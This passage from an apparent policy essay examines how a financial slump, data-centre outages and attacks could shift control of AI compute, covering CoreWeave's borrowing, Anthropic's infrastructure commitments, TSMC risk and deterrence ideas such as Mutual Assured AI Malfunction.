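CoreWeave's borrowing shows how a bust could shift control before anyone goes bankrupt. In late November, its ordinary bonds yielded about 18%, while its banks were discussing a rate of 7% to 7.5% on a $4.5 billion loan to buy chips for Meta, because lenders trusted Meta to pay. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company would finance most of its future investment with loans backed by customer contracts. A neocloud in that position has a strong reason to build for the richest companies, and start-ups will find it harder to rent the compute they need.

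Mergers would then concentrate compute further. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy GlobalData that neoclouds without strong financial backing will have to merge or sell themselves. If the five hyperscalers bought a third of the chips they don't already own, their share of the world total would rise from 71% to about 81%.

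A bust might also spread control more widely. Bankrupt companies sell their equipment cheaply, and a university or public body might afford chips that are far beyond its budget today. The hyperscalers might be unable to afford all of it, since Alphabet's shares had fallen about 35% from their mid-year level and the debt of Oracle, another of the five, had become much more expensive to insure. Concentration could also increase without a bust. According to an opinion piece in Mint, no more than two or three firms will succeed in any case, because large providers have lower costs.

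Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, sees a crash as a chance for reform. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that lawmakers should write policies beforehand instead of improvising in a crisis. Scherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, argues against rescuing the companies with public money. Both share Wheeler's view that governments should prepare, but they may be too optimistic about how governments behave in a crisis. Officials are then under pressure to arrange a quick sale, and the largest rivals are usually the only buyers with enough money.

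#### How financial trouble could spread

AI companies depend on one another through very large spending commitments. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals, of which it can't cancel $498 billion even if it never uses the chips. The flotation in November raised $91 billion, less than a fifth of the amount it can't cancel. If Anthropic's revenue disappointed, its computing suppliers would suffer too. In 2026 it committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both of which are preparing to float.

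Suppliers also help to finance their customers. IT-Online reports GlobalData's warning that chipmakers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all lose money at once if demand slows. The European Central Bank is worried about the same circular links, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). This is the same common-cause failure as in the example of the ten companies, because the system looks diversified but its lenders and cloud providers all depend on the same few developers' sales.

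A change in one person's job can affect the whole system. When Jensen Huang left as head of Nvidia in November, the uncertainty affected shares across the industry. Nvidia brought him back after 11 days, which Ferguson, in *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI*, attributes mainly to a desire to calm the stock market. A board that reverses its decision because of the market's reaction has limited power to oversee its chief executive, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

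By early December the shock had made new computing capacity more expensive, but there was no sign that it had cut off existing supply. A default by CoreWeave would not necessarily cut it off either, because its chips would still work and creditors would want somebody to keep paying for them. But control of the chips would pass to others, possibly lenders who had made no promises about safety.

A slump could weaken governance before it reduces compute supply. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when money was still plentiful, and a slump would make a voluntary pause even harder. Staff might also find it harder to object because mergers and hiring freezes leave them with fewer places to go, although a fall in the share price means they have less equity to lose by leaving.

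Concentration helps to explain why the risk from heavy borrowing is shared, because many suppliers depend on the same few customers. It didn't cause the borrowing, since fifty developers could have been just as optimistic. Compute is more central here than in most of the disputes over staff, because the debts pay for chips and the buildings that hold them.

### Attacks and outages

Data centres can fail without anyone attacking them. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down more than 600 official computer systems and destroyed civil servants' files that had no outside backup. The following month, a software fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Neither accident concerned AI training, but both show how losing one site or region can stop many organisations that seem unconnected.

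Most frontier developers could survive a single accident better than a coordinated attack. For physical attacks, the concentration of chips in a few places matters more than the concentration of ownership. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list in May 2026 together had at least 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Destroying all five would leave most of the world's compute intact, but it would hit four of the five leading American developers at once. Google, the largest owner, would escape because its campuses are smaller and more numerous.

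An attack on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, or a blockade of the island, would leave existing chips running, but almost nobody could buy new ones of the most advanced kind. Companies that already had large clusters would keep their lead for longer, because rivals could not catch up by buying more chips. The shock would hit every chip designer at the same time, mainly because manufacturing is so concentrated.

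Some strategists want to use this vulnerability to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will not let a rival gain control of the world through AI. If one state tried to build superintelligence, others could sabotage the project, first with spying and covert interference, then with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

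The threat of attack is most effective when training is concentrated. Suppose an attack on any one site has a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and the attacker has to disable every site to stop the project. The chance of stopping it is 90% with one site, 59% with five and 28% with twelve. An attacker also doesn't need the owner's consent, whereas an inspector or embedded evaluator does.

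Barnett and Scher examine a similar scenario, which they call Threat of Sabotage. They think it could slow AI development without much cooperation. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high under a national project, but the danger of war as high. They also doubt that it would be stable, because it depends on rivals being able to see and damage each other's projects. Rivals can probably do both while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in large clusters, but distributed training could change that.

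Mistakes would be a serious danger. An attacker that couldn't tell what a data centre was doing might bomb one that ran a hospital's software. It might also strike early because it feared losing the chance later. Shared kill switches, like those in Forethought's plan for an international project, would let other governments stop a training run without bombing anything, but the country hosting the chips would have to agree to them first.

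Deterrence also complicates security for governments. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. A company that protected its models perfectly would keep them from terrorists but weaken the deterrent. A state that spread its training across hundreds of small sites to survive an attack would also weaken the deterrent, and would make the training harder for inspectors to find.
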